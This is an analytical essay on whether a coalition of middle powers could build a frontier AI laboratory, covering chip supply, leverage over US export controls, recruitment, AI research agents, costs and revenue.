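Huawei's production figures show how much a good designer loses without foreign suppliers. Its best chip of 2025, the 910C, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would reach only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Unlike Huawei, a coalition could buy ASML's best lithography machines, but building factories around them and learning to run them would take far longer than the project's four years.

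A domestic chip programme might be worth more as a bargaining tool than as a source of chips. Leicht observes that Washington has been willing to sell chips to China partly because a ban would push Chinese industry to develop its own. Washington has no such reason to sell to allies, who have no comparable chip industry. A serious European or Korean programme might create that reason, though only after years of spending.

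### How the coercion shield would work

None of the four substitutes would keep the project near the frontier for long. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition promises to withhold supplies that American chip companies need if the United States stops chip sales. He lists extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries join, memory. He directs the threat at Nvidia as much as at the government, because Nvidia depends on these supplies and could lobby Washington to let chip sales continue.

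| What the coalition withholds | Who controls it | When American companies would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | The Netherlands | Slowly, as new factories open late |
| Servicing of existing machines | The Netherlands | Perhaps 12 to 18 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly South Korea | Once stocks run out |
| Metals and specialised materials | Japan, Australia, Canada and others | Depends on stocks and other suppliers |

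If the United States moves first, BIS can stop Nvidia's sales to the coalition within days. The project then keeps its existing chips but gets no new ones. Nvidia loses perhaps $30 billion a year in sales, unless other customers buy the chips.

The coalition then has to respond. The Dutch government would make the most important decision, because it licenses ASML's exports. The EU has had a law against economic coercion since 2023, but member states must first agree that coercion has taken place, which takes months.

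A Dutch embargo would hit ASML's customers, chiefly TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron. It would not reach Nvidia directly, because Nvidia owns no chip factories. Those companies' existing machines would keep working for some time. According to an estimate in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the share of usable chips from China's older ASML machines would start to fall 12 to 18 months after servicing stopped. If EUV machines behave similarly, the coalition would go without new chips for a year or more before Nvidia's output suffered much. TSMC also makes the chips the coalition wants to buy, so disrupting its factories would eventually reduce the project's own supply.

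Withholding memory would work much faster, because factories attach it near the end of production. Nvidia consumes about half the world's high-bandwidth memory, and supply is so tight that the company is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip. If Samsung and SK Hynix stopped deliveries, Nvidia could ship few finished chips once its stocks ran out, and Micron could replace only part of the shortfall. But Leicht doubts that South Korea, which controls this supply, would join, and the members he does expect could do serious damage only slowly.

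Leicht responds reasonably to the problem of timing by pointing out that a threat can work before anyone carries it out. Chip companies plan factories years ahead, and investors would not wait for machines to fail before selling Nvidia's shares. The coalition also asks for little, since Washington would only have to let an American company keep selling its products to a project that many Americans would expect to fail. Leicht thinks the government would rather tolerate that than risk the supply chain behind its own AI.

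### What the United States could do in reply

The machines that the Dutch would withhold depend on American technology. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines at Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the laser from Trumpf, both German. No reliable figure exists for the American share of a machine's value, but that share matters less than the fact that ASML cannot build one without Cymer.

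Congress is considering how to use this dependence. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking tools 150 days to match American restrictions on China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains that if they missed the deadline, BIS could claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology.

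Such authority would be less useful against the coercion shield, because export controls can stop ASML from sending a machine to China but cannot force it to send one to Taiwan. Washington could cut off ASML's light sources, but that would hurt the same factories as the Dutch embargo. It might instead order ASML's American subsidiaries to keep servicing machines, which would work until the subsidiaries ran out of European parts.

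The United States would therefore probably respond in other areas. It could put tariffs on German cars, delay spare parts for European fighter aircraft, restrict cloud services, or cut off its AI models again. guywj calls this "escalation dominance", meaning that the United States can escalate a dispute through security, finance and trade further than its opponent can. A country that depends on American forces for its defence would find it hard to continue a dispute over chips once that defence was part of it.

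Each side could do the other great harm, but the coalition would suffer first. Its project would stop growing at once and its exporters could face tariffs within weeks, while most of the American losses would come a year or more later. The shield would work best if American officials believed the coalition could hold out until then, but Dutch behaviour so far gives them little reason to believe it.

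### What the Dutch have done under pressure

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. Chinese companies instead bought more than $13 billion worth of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026. Huawei's Ascend chips are made with those machines. guywj concludes that ASML has brought Europe almost no influence and has only attracted more American pressure, even though it is as strong a chokepoint as any middle power could hope to hold.

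The Dutch took a firmer position in November 2026, when they formally rejected the MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and the harm to ASML. The bill would end servicing as well as sales in China, and IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales there are at risk.

These decisions suggest that the Netherlands complies when compliance is fairly cheap and resists when it threatens ASML's business. That pattern counts against the coercion shield. ASML sells almost nothing in Europe, so an embargo on the factories that supply Nvidia would cost it most of its revenue outside China. The Dutch would have to accept a much larger loss than the one that led them to reject the American bill, for the sake of a laboratory they shared with dozens of other countries. No Dutch government has ever withheld ASML's machines from an American ally to put pressure on Washington.

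### Keeping the coalition together

No country could carry out the threat alone. The Netherlands has the machines but could not withstand American tariffs by itself, and it would need Germany to keep supplying mirrors and lasers. Other members would have to compensate the Dutch and share the burden of American retaliation.

Leicht chose the EU, Canada and Australia as likely members because he thinks they share values, could act at short notice and have something substantial to offer. Europe would bring money and industry, Canada would bring talent, and both Canada and Australia would provide places to build data centres. He has doubts about Britain, Japan and South Korea, largely because they need American security guarantees. He adds that relations with Washington can deteriorate quickly, as Canada's did. He would charge latecomers a higher price. Other countries could pay for guaranteed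 access to the models without getting a vote.

South Korea and Japan would strengthen the shield most. The coalition may never start if it waits for them, but if it starts without them, its threat will take effect slowly. It could also admit them too early and lose them at the worst moment, which Leicht considers very dangerous.

The United States could break up the coalition by offering one member what the group was demanding for everyone. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether anyone could count on the British to refuse. If the Netherlands accepted a similar offer, perhaps with the MATCH Act withdrawn, the coalition would lose its main source of leverage.

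To hold the group together, Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, with no way to take them back if they leave. A member that left early would also lose its share in the laboratory. It would gain by leaving only if the American offer and avoiding punishment were together worth more than that share.

The arrangement would protect the project's funding better than its bargaining position. A government can put money into a common fund, but it cannot easily hand over its future decisions about export licences, because a new parliament could change them. The penalty for leaving would also be weakest when the coalition needed it most. Once the United States had cut off the chips, a share in the laboratory would be worth much less, and an American offer would look more attractive. The coalition could partly strengthen the penalty by making defectors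 repay subsidies or give up an unrelated benefit that kept its value, though few governments would sign such terms at the start.

### Using the same leverage to get American models

guywj would pool the same chokepoints but bargain for access to American models first. His coalition would combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. He admits that Washington could pick off its members one by one. But since the moonshot could fail in exactly the same way, he would rather find out whether the coalition holds before spending $500 billion. If it did hold and access still proved unreliable, the members could use the alliance they had built to start the larger project.

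His plan has another advantage he does not mention. American companies want foreign customers for their models, and an ally that buys those models remains dependent on the United States. Washington would give up less by promising access to them than by supplying chips for a competitor, so the same threat would be more likely to succeed.

Leicht would reply that a promise of access doesn't protect anyone from the next directive. The government ordered the June restrictions three days after Fable's release, but an embargo on lithography machines would take more than a year to do damage. The coalition would have to keep its threat credible for as long as it relied on American models, while the moonshot needs the threat to stay credible for about four years, or longer if the laboratory wants new American chips after that.

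Trying access first also carries a risk that guywj leaves out. If a coalition threatened an embargo and then backed down, Washington would learn which member gave way and what it accepted in return. The United States could use the following years to fund a second source of the machines and materials it had nearly lost, and nobody would take the coalition's next threat as seriously. The members could reduce that risk by starting with a small request that Washington could easily grant, such as several months' notice before any cut-off, and by threatening an embargo only in a dispute where they were prepared to impose it.

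## Recruiting researchers and gaining access to AI research agents

A coalition with money, electricity and chips would still need people who know how to train a frontier model. Published papers explain the general method, but laboratories keep much of the rest secret, including how to mix the training data, which designs keep improving at larger scale, and how to write good practice problems for reinforcement learning.

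Anthropic closely guards its knowledge of how to speed up AI research. METR, an evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the company's speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The records METR saw attributed progress to particular staff members, as Zvi notes, and a rival could try to hire those people.

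Leicht calls such hiring "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Researchers who change employers cannot legally take code or documents, but they remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone could save a new laboratory months of work. He therefore wants most of the project's engineers to come from frontier laboratories. He also expects hiring to yield less information in future, because laboratories are restricting what each employee can see and researchers who work with AI agents have less need to share information with each other.

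The project could also absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Leicht would not build it around them, because he thinks the best researchers would refuse to join companies they see as failures.

### What the staff would cost

Leicht plans for three groups of staff and a one-off payment to compensate them for the shares they would give up by leaving their current employers. The last column is calculated from his totals.

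| Item | People | Cost over four years | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | about 7 | $2.5 billion | $89 million a year |
| Senior researchers | about 150 | $10 billion | $17 million a year |
| Technical staff | about 3,000 | $40 billion | $3.3 million a year |
| Replacing forfeited shares | all of them | $10 billion | $3.2 million, once |

These items add up to $62.5 billion, though he gives the total as about $65 billion. His figure for senior researchers is more than twice what the salaries he proposes would cost. At $5 to $8 million a year each, 150 people would cost $3 to $4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this lowers the total to between $55 and $57 billion. But he offers the numbers only as a guide to the order of magnitude, and most of the money goes to the 3,000 technical staff.

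Researchers' pay is so high because American laboratories pay partly in shares, which employees come to own in stages over several years. Employees who leave early lose the shares they do not yet own. The project would have to compensate recruits for those lost shares and then pay in cash what a laboratory pays in stock, since few recruits would expect to get rich from a state-backed company.

Leicht made his estimate in June 2026, five months before Anthropic went public. The listing makes some people easier to recruit. Employees can sell the shares they already own once any restrictions on sales end, so they no longer have to stay until the company lists. Someone who is already rich may also care more about the work than the salary.

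But their unvested shares now have a public price, and early employees received theirs when the company was worth far less. If the average recruit gave up $10 million in shares, replacing those shares would cost about $32 billion instead of $10 billion. The price also moves quickly. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing and were about 45 per cent above it on 4 December, according to Fortune. Recruiting would cost the project least after a fall in the market, when guaranteed cash looks better than shares.

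### Whether researchers would come home

Leicht suspects that many researchers from middle powers now working in America feel some loyalty to their home countries and would welcome a new challenge, but he gives no figures. The best-known AI companies outside America and China are weak evidence that many would return. Mistral's three founders had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta in Paris, and two of Cohere's founders had worked for Google in Toronto, so these founders did not have to move countries to leave their American employers. Yann LeCun is a clearer case of return, since he based AMI in Paris after decades of working in the United States.

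The European and Canadian offices of American companies may be the best places to start recruiting. Leicht proposes spreading the project over several cities to suit its staff, and offering fast visas. Woodward and Rogoyski are more pessimistic. They list control over where AI talent works among the forms of sovereignty that most states cannot achieve.

The US government could also make it harder for Americans to join the project. In 2022 BIS required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar rule for work at foreign AI laboratories would keep many experienced people out, though it would not stop a French citizen from returning to France.

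Leicht would begin with the founders, because researchers judge a new laboratory by its leaders' "research taste", their sense of which ideas are worth testing. Recruits would also want those leaders to be able to act on their judgement without asking a committee of governments.

### How much of the work AI agents do

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing by the company in October. People still chose most of what to build, so this figure does not measure Claude's share of the research.

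Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a broader measure, by which Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's main internal platform, roughly ten for every human Leicht would employ.

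OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that AI agents help more with some research tasks than with others. In October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code to serve models to users.

METR's tests give higher figures. They measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It found that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

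OpenAI's success rates imply a time horizon of only two or three hours in its own research. Part of the difference from METR's estimate may arise because METR timed skilled programmers who were not always specialists in the task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an estimate that specialists could be up to ten times faster. He also calculates that agents reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

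Agents are weakest at the judgement Leicht wants from his founders. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Good people therefore remain essential, but without agents they would have to do by hand a great deal of work that rival projects automate.

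### What limits the laboratories set

Anthropic's terms of service ban customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI's and Google's terms have long included similar bans. In June 2026 Anthropic also built a restriction into Fable 5 that limits its effectiveness on requests about frontier model development, according to the model's technical documentation, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). The documentation's examples include systems for initial training, for spreading training over many chips, and for designing AI processors.

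Anthropic at first intended to weaken Fable's answers to such requests without telling the user. Researchers objected so strongly that it changed its plan a day after the release. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable would now openly pass the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It apologised for the secrecy but kept the restriction.

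The project would therefore need a special contract. Leicht hopes that OpenAI might agree to one to look more open than Anthropic, or that the project could offer to run the agents on its own chips. He told 80,000 Hours that a laboratory might sell the Europeans 3,000 seats on its coding agent for about a billion euros if it expected them to fail.

He budgets $3 billion for foreign agents over the first 18 months. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October. If 3,000 people did the same for 375 working days, the bill would be $2.7 billion, close to his estimate. But use at OpenAI had risen 62 per cent in a month, and the top tenth of its researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day. If 300 of the project's staff used that much, their agents alone would cost about $2.6 billion.

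Chinese open-weight models are the fallback. Nobody can switch them off once the project has downloaded them, and they are only months behind the best public American models. Leicht thinks that relying on them would make the project even harder. It would still be much better than having no agents.

### When the gap grows

Suppose that AI agents make the leader's research a times as fast as it would be without them, and the follower's b times as fast. If the two laboratories are otherwise equal and neither copies the other, the follower's delay behind the leader changes like this:

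change in the gap each month = 1 − b ÷ a

In one month the follower makes progress that would take the leader b ÷ a months. If a is 2 and b is 1.5, the follower falls a quarter of a month further behind every month, so a six-month gap becomes twelve months after two years. If b equals a, the gap stays at six months. If b somehow reaches 2.5, the follower catches up in two years.

The evidence for a and b varies widely. The doubling that METR found suggests that a is about 2 for Anthropic. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

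OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. Tadepalli's formula, which combines research labour and compute, converts these answers into research speeds.

Having only older AI agents could slow a project's research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people used either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, a model about four months older, to make a training script run faster. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as productive.

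| Assumption | b ÷ a | Added delay after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No agents, and they double the leader's speed | 0.50 | 12 months |
| No agents, and they raise the leader's speed 1.4 times | 0.71 | 7 months |
| No agents, valued at 40 per cent of staff | 0.76 | 6 months |
| No agents, valued at 30 per cent of compute | 0.85 | 4 months |
| Older agents, as in METR's pilot | 0.72 | 7 months |

The estimates for a project with no agents probably exaggerate its handicap, because it could always use open-weight ones. The last row assumes that one task is typical of all research, and Fable's fallback is a newer model than the one METR tested. But leading developers have better models than they sell. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best unreleased model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without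 AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5.

Leicht argues that a permanent follower could never keep up, because the leader's agents would keep improving faster. The follower would fall further behind in capability, but not necessarily in time. Suppose a leader works at normal speed for one year and double speed the next, while a follower starts a year later and repeats the same steps with equally good tools. After the follower's first year, it is still 12 months behind, but the leader has made 24 months of normal progress during that year. For a country worried about falling behind militarily, the capability gap may matter more than the time lag.

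### How far compute and shared ideas help

Agents save less time if researchers spend most of their day waiting for experiments. Under Tadepalli's formula, making staff 12 times as productive with the same compute would speed up research almost fourfold, but METR found only about a doubling. Either the staff overestimated their own productivity, or something other than labour slowed the research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

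METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop Anthropic from speeding up over the next year, though it was not confident of this. A project with fewer chips would run into that shortage sooner. If it used the older agents in METR's pilot and had half the leader's research compute, it would work at 53 per cent of the leader's speed and fall about 11 months behind over two years.

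Ideas also spread through papers, open-weight models and people who change jobs. If the follower can copy enough each month to close a fixed share of the gap, the gap eventually settles at

(1 − b ÷ a) ÷ share copied each month

When b ÷ a is 0.75 and the follower closes 10 per cent of the gap each month, it ends up 2.5 months behind. If secrecy cuts that share to 5 per cent, it ends up five months behind. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a laboratory with worse tools could stay a steady distance behind, as Chinese developers have done. They also illustrate why Anthropic's redactions matter to a newcomer.

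Hiring gives the project much of this knowledge at once, but that knowledge goes out of date. If research really has doubled in speed, what a recruit learned at Anthropic becomes outdated twice as fast as before, so the project would have to keep hiring from the leading companies after filling its 3,000 posts.

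## Paying for the project and replacing public money with revenue

A frontier laboratory has to keep replacing its chips and models and updating its staff's knowledge, so its costs continue for as long as it operates. Leicht's $500 billion covers the first four years. After that, the coalition would need either paying customers or another large grant from its member governments.

### Leicht's budget

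Leicht adds up seven items and calls the result an informed guess. The last column gives the total if one item costs twice his estimate and the others stay the same.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) | Total if this item doubled ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275 to 300 | 761 to 811 |
| Interim compute | 25 | 511 to 536 |
| Energy | 13 | 499 to 524 |
| Buying existing firms | 25 | 511 to 536 |
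| Staff | about 65 | 551 to 576 |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | 489 to 514 |
| Payments to limit domestic opposition | 80 | 566 to 591 |
| Total | 486 to 511 | |

An error in the figure for chips and data centres would matter most, but that figure is the best supported of the large ones because independent estimates of the cost per gigawatt are fairly close. The staff cost estimate is probably $8 to $10 billion too high, based on Leicht's own salary figures.

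The $80 billion for limiting opposition is the weakest number, and Leicht does not derive it. He lists what it would buy, including cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and "AI dividends" for people the project harms. He also notes that governments spent far more during Covid and the energy crisis. The $80 billion comes to about $150 for each of the roughly 520 million people in the EU, Canada and Australia. That might settle complaints about electricity bills, but compensating people for lost jobs would cost much more.

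The $25 billion for acquisitions is already out of date. Leicht wanted to buy about half of the coalition's AI sector at close to its value in June 2026, when Mistral's most recent funding round had valued the company at 11.7 billion euros. In September investors valued Mistral at 21 billion euros, or about $24 billion, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. Buying Mistral alone would now take nearly all of the $25 billion. If the acquisitions and the payments both cost twice as much as planned, the total would rise to between $591 and $616 billion.

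Some costs are missing altogether, including interest, which at 3 per cent on $500 billion of debt would come to $15 billion a year. The project would also need a sales organisation once it had a product. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partners at $3.2 billion in the first half of the year, most of it fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

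### What governments could afford

The budget averages about $125 billion a year. Brookings reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, so the project's annual spending would be between a sixth and a fifth of that. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to future purchases and leases, almost all of it for compute, though some of its agreements run for up to 20 years.

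European governments have approved sums like this before. In 2020 the EU agreed a recovery fund, NextGenerationEU, worth about 800 billion euros in current prices. In 2022 Germany authorised 200 billion euros to protect households and companies from energy prices, and drew on only part of it. In 2025 it created a 500 billion euro infrastructure fund to spend over twelve years. Leicht's total, about 430 billion euros, is a little over half of the EU fund and somewhat less than Germany's infrastructure fund. Spending in each of the four years would be well under 1 per cent of the EU's economic output, even if Canada and Australia pay nothing.

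The comparison is fair on size but otherwise makes the project look better than it should. Voters could see what the energy money did for their bills. Much of the recovery and infrastructure money also went to domestic builders and suppliers, whose taxes returned some of it to the state. The project would send $190 to $240 billion abroad for chips and related equipment before it had a product. Leicht told Reed (2026) that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share, since the plan has no business case and is exposed to American pressure and domestic politics.

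Joint borrowing would be especially hard to arrange. The EU's members would have to agree unanimously on its long-term budget and on any new source of revenue, which national parliaments would also have to ratify. The EU starts repaying the debt from its 2020 fund in 2028, in the middle of the project. Brookings also expects opponents to challenge the legal basis of a new common debt in court. It favours a "European Strategic AI Bond" for a broader programme in industrial AI, but acknowledges that such a programme needs hundreds of billions, while the most plausible existing instruments could provide tens of billions. A few large countries could borrow separately and sign a treaty, which would avoid the unanimity rule but leave fewer taxpayers to share the risk.

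### Public ownership on the Airbus model

Leicht wants the laboratory to operate as a private company with its own management, in which each government would hold shares in proportion to its contribution. If the project succeeded, the governments could sell some shares on European stock markets and keep enough to retain control. Leicht describes the result as a volatile and overconcentrated sovereign wealth fund.

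His model is Airbus, which France and Germany set up in 1970 and other European countries later joined. Governments lent it money to develop new aircraft and recovered the loans through a charge on each aircraft sold. Brookings says Airbus succeeded because it was a proper company with a balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery, and binding orders from airlines. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for delivering.

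Airbus also offers some reassurance about dependence on American suppliers, since its first airliner flew with General Electric engines. Its finances are a less encouraging guide for an AI laboratory. Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, and an airliner can sell for decades after its development is paid for, whereas a frontier model earns its best revenue for a few months. A government that waited thirty years to get its money back would have to pay for dozens of generations of models in the meantime.

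The shares could still be worth a great deal. OpenAI recently lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. If success meant owning a company worth that much and failure meant getting nothing back, a $500 billion investment would break even at a 40 per cent chance of success. If the project instead produced a company worth as much as Mistral, the governments would recover about 5 per cent of their money. These figures leave out the strategic value of having a frontier model, which is the reason for the project, but a finance ministry would want to know how much of the money was buying strategic value rather than a financial return.

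### How the revenue flywheel works

American laboratories pay for much of their progress through what the industry calls a revenue flywheel. Anthropic's 2026 figures illustrate each step.

1. The laboratory releases a model that can do work its customers value. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.
2. Existing customers buy more and new ones arrive. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers each worth at least $100,000 a year at the end of September, up from about 950 a year earlier.
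3. The laboratory pays for the compute that serves those customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that this took 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. Partner fees and marketing took another 19 cents, which left 66.
4. The laboratory spends the remainder on research staff and compute, and raises more from investors who expect further growth.
5. The research produces the next model, and the loop begins again.

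Anthropic's revenue had only recently begun to cover its costs. In the first quarter of 2025, the company earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, and it made its first operating profit. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates that the company generated about $3.45 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after capital investments of only $482 million.

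Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it had reached the frontier with only about $9.4 billion of its investors' money. A sceptical minister might ask why Leicht estimates that a coalition needs fifty times as much.

Anthropic rents most of its hardware, so other companies carry the capital cost of the chips and buildings. Customers also paid for much of its research. It started in 2021, when frontier models cost far less to train, and could grow along with the market. A coalition that began in 2027 would have to pay for the current scale from the start, without customers to help fund it. It could reduce the initial outlay by renting more of its hardware, if it accepted that the owner of the chips might be able to take them away.

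### When revenue could replace the subsidy

A simple model gives the money that taxpayers would have to provide each year:

yearly subsidy = C − mR

C is the cost of staying at the frontier, R is revenue, and m is the share of revenue left after the laboratory has served its customers. Suppose C grows by a factor g each year and R by a factor h. If h is larger than g, the laboratory breaks even after

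ln(C ÷ mR) ÷ ln(h ÷ g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. C ÷ mR measures how many times larger the cost is than the usable revenue at the start, and this ratio shrinks by a factor of h ÷ g every year. If revenue grows no faster than cost, a laboratory that starts with a subsidy needs one forever.

Suppose that staying at the frontier costs $60 billion in the first year and that this cost grows by half each year. Suppose also that revenue triples each year and that half of it is left after paying to serve customers. A laboratory that starts with $1 billion of revenue breaks even after 6.9 years, and one that starts with $10 billion after 3.6 years. Taxpayers would provide about $1.4 trillion in subsidies over seven years in the first case and $290 billion over four years in the second.

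Anthropic's accounts allow more realistic values. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Those expenses included $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If serving costs, fees and marketing took the same share of revenue as in the first half, the remaining expenses, excluding those charges, were about $9.8 billion. That makes C roughly $40 billion a year and m 0.66. For comparison, Leicht's spending on compute, energy, staff and agents averages $95 to $102 billion a year, but much of it buys hardware that would still work after the four years.

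The growth rates are harder to choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was up about 1,200 per cent on a year earlier, and spending on compute and infrastructure was up 329 per cent, which gives an h of about 13 and a g of about 4.3. In the third quarter, however, revenue grew 47 per cent and compute spending about 75 per cent. If those rates continued for a year, h would be about 4.6 and g about 9.5.

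| Case | C ($ billion) | m | g | h | Starting revenue ($ billion) | Years to break even | Yearly revenue by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, few customers | 60 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 6.9 | $2 trillion |
| Illustrative, more customers | 60 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 | 3.6 | $510 billion |
| Anthropic's cost and margin | 40 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 5.9 | $670 billion |
| The same, with its growth over nine months | 40 | 0.66 | 4.3 | 13 | 1 | 3.7 | over $13 trillion |
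| The same, with its growth in the third quarter | 40 | 0.66 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 1 | never | none |

The last column shows why the break-even dates should not be taken literally. Revenue of $13 trillion would be more than half of the EU's economic output, so no company can keep growing thirteenfold for four years. Even the illustrative cases end with revenue between ten and forty times what OpenAI earns today. The model also produces opposite results for one company depending on whether the growth rates come from nine months or from three. One quarter is a short period, and Anthropic attributes its operating loss mainly to compute it bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

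A treasury may find a static version of the calculation more useful. If the cost of staying at the frontier levelled off at $40 billion a year, a laboratory with Anthropic's margin would need about $61 billion in annual revenue to fund itself. Anthropic is slightly above that level at its third-quarter pace, and no other company that sells only AI is known to have reached it.

### What second place earns

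OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below the company's target. People close to the company at least partly blamed the poor reception of its latest model. Annualised revenue is an informal measure and OpenAI does not explain how it calculates the figure, so the comparison with the quarterly revenue in Anthropic's filing is rough.

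OpenAI's revenue grew 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, then stopped growing almost as soon as customers were disappointed in a new model, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and expects to use $45 billion in cash this year. OpenAI is second in this market and brings in tens of billions of dollars, but it has not yet covered its costs.

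The leading laboratory doesn't take all the revenue. Anthropic had a bad third quarter by its own standards, which Zvi attributes to several unpopular models and a strong one from OpenAI, but its revenue still grew by 47 per cent. A few months later the two companies had changed places. A laboratory can evidently survive being behind for a quarter or two if it has large reserves and returns to the front. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, and its enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter. A publicly funded laboratory could also survive a bad year, provided its governments didn't end the project because of it.

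SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also rents Nvidia chips to its rival Anthropic under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029. Tom's Hardware reports that the payments will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity, expected in December 2026. At that rate, SpaceXAI would earn $37 billion a year from Anthropic, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue. The best explanation is that the chips earn more running Claude than running Grok.

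A laboratory with plenty of chips and a weaker model may find it more profitable to rent out its chips, which would defeat the project's purpose. But renting them out could also let the coalition recover some of its costs if the project failed. Three million chips would bring in $139 billion a year at the roughly $5.30 per chip-hour that Anthropic has been paying SpaceXAI, and still $35 billion at a quarter of that price. The coalition should count on much less than the full amount, because so many chips would push prices down, and Anthropic can end the SpaceXAI agreements with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

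Mistral shows how a much smaller company can survive with models behind the frontier. Its annualised revenue rose from $20 million to more than $400 million in the year to February 2026, Observer reports. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expected that figure to pass $1 billion by the end of the year. After the September funding round, he said Mistral would exceed that target but gave no new figure, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*.

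Samsung led Mistral's 3 billion euro funding round, together with the private-equity firm PSG and the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose backers include the European Commission. It was the largest sale of shares to private investors that a European technology company had made. At the rate OpenAI uses up cash, the money would last about four weeks. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that it would give the company compute comparable to that of the Chinese laboratories. That is a realistic goal for a follower, but Mistral would still have far less compute than the leaders.

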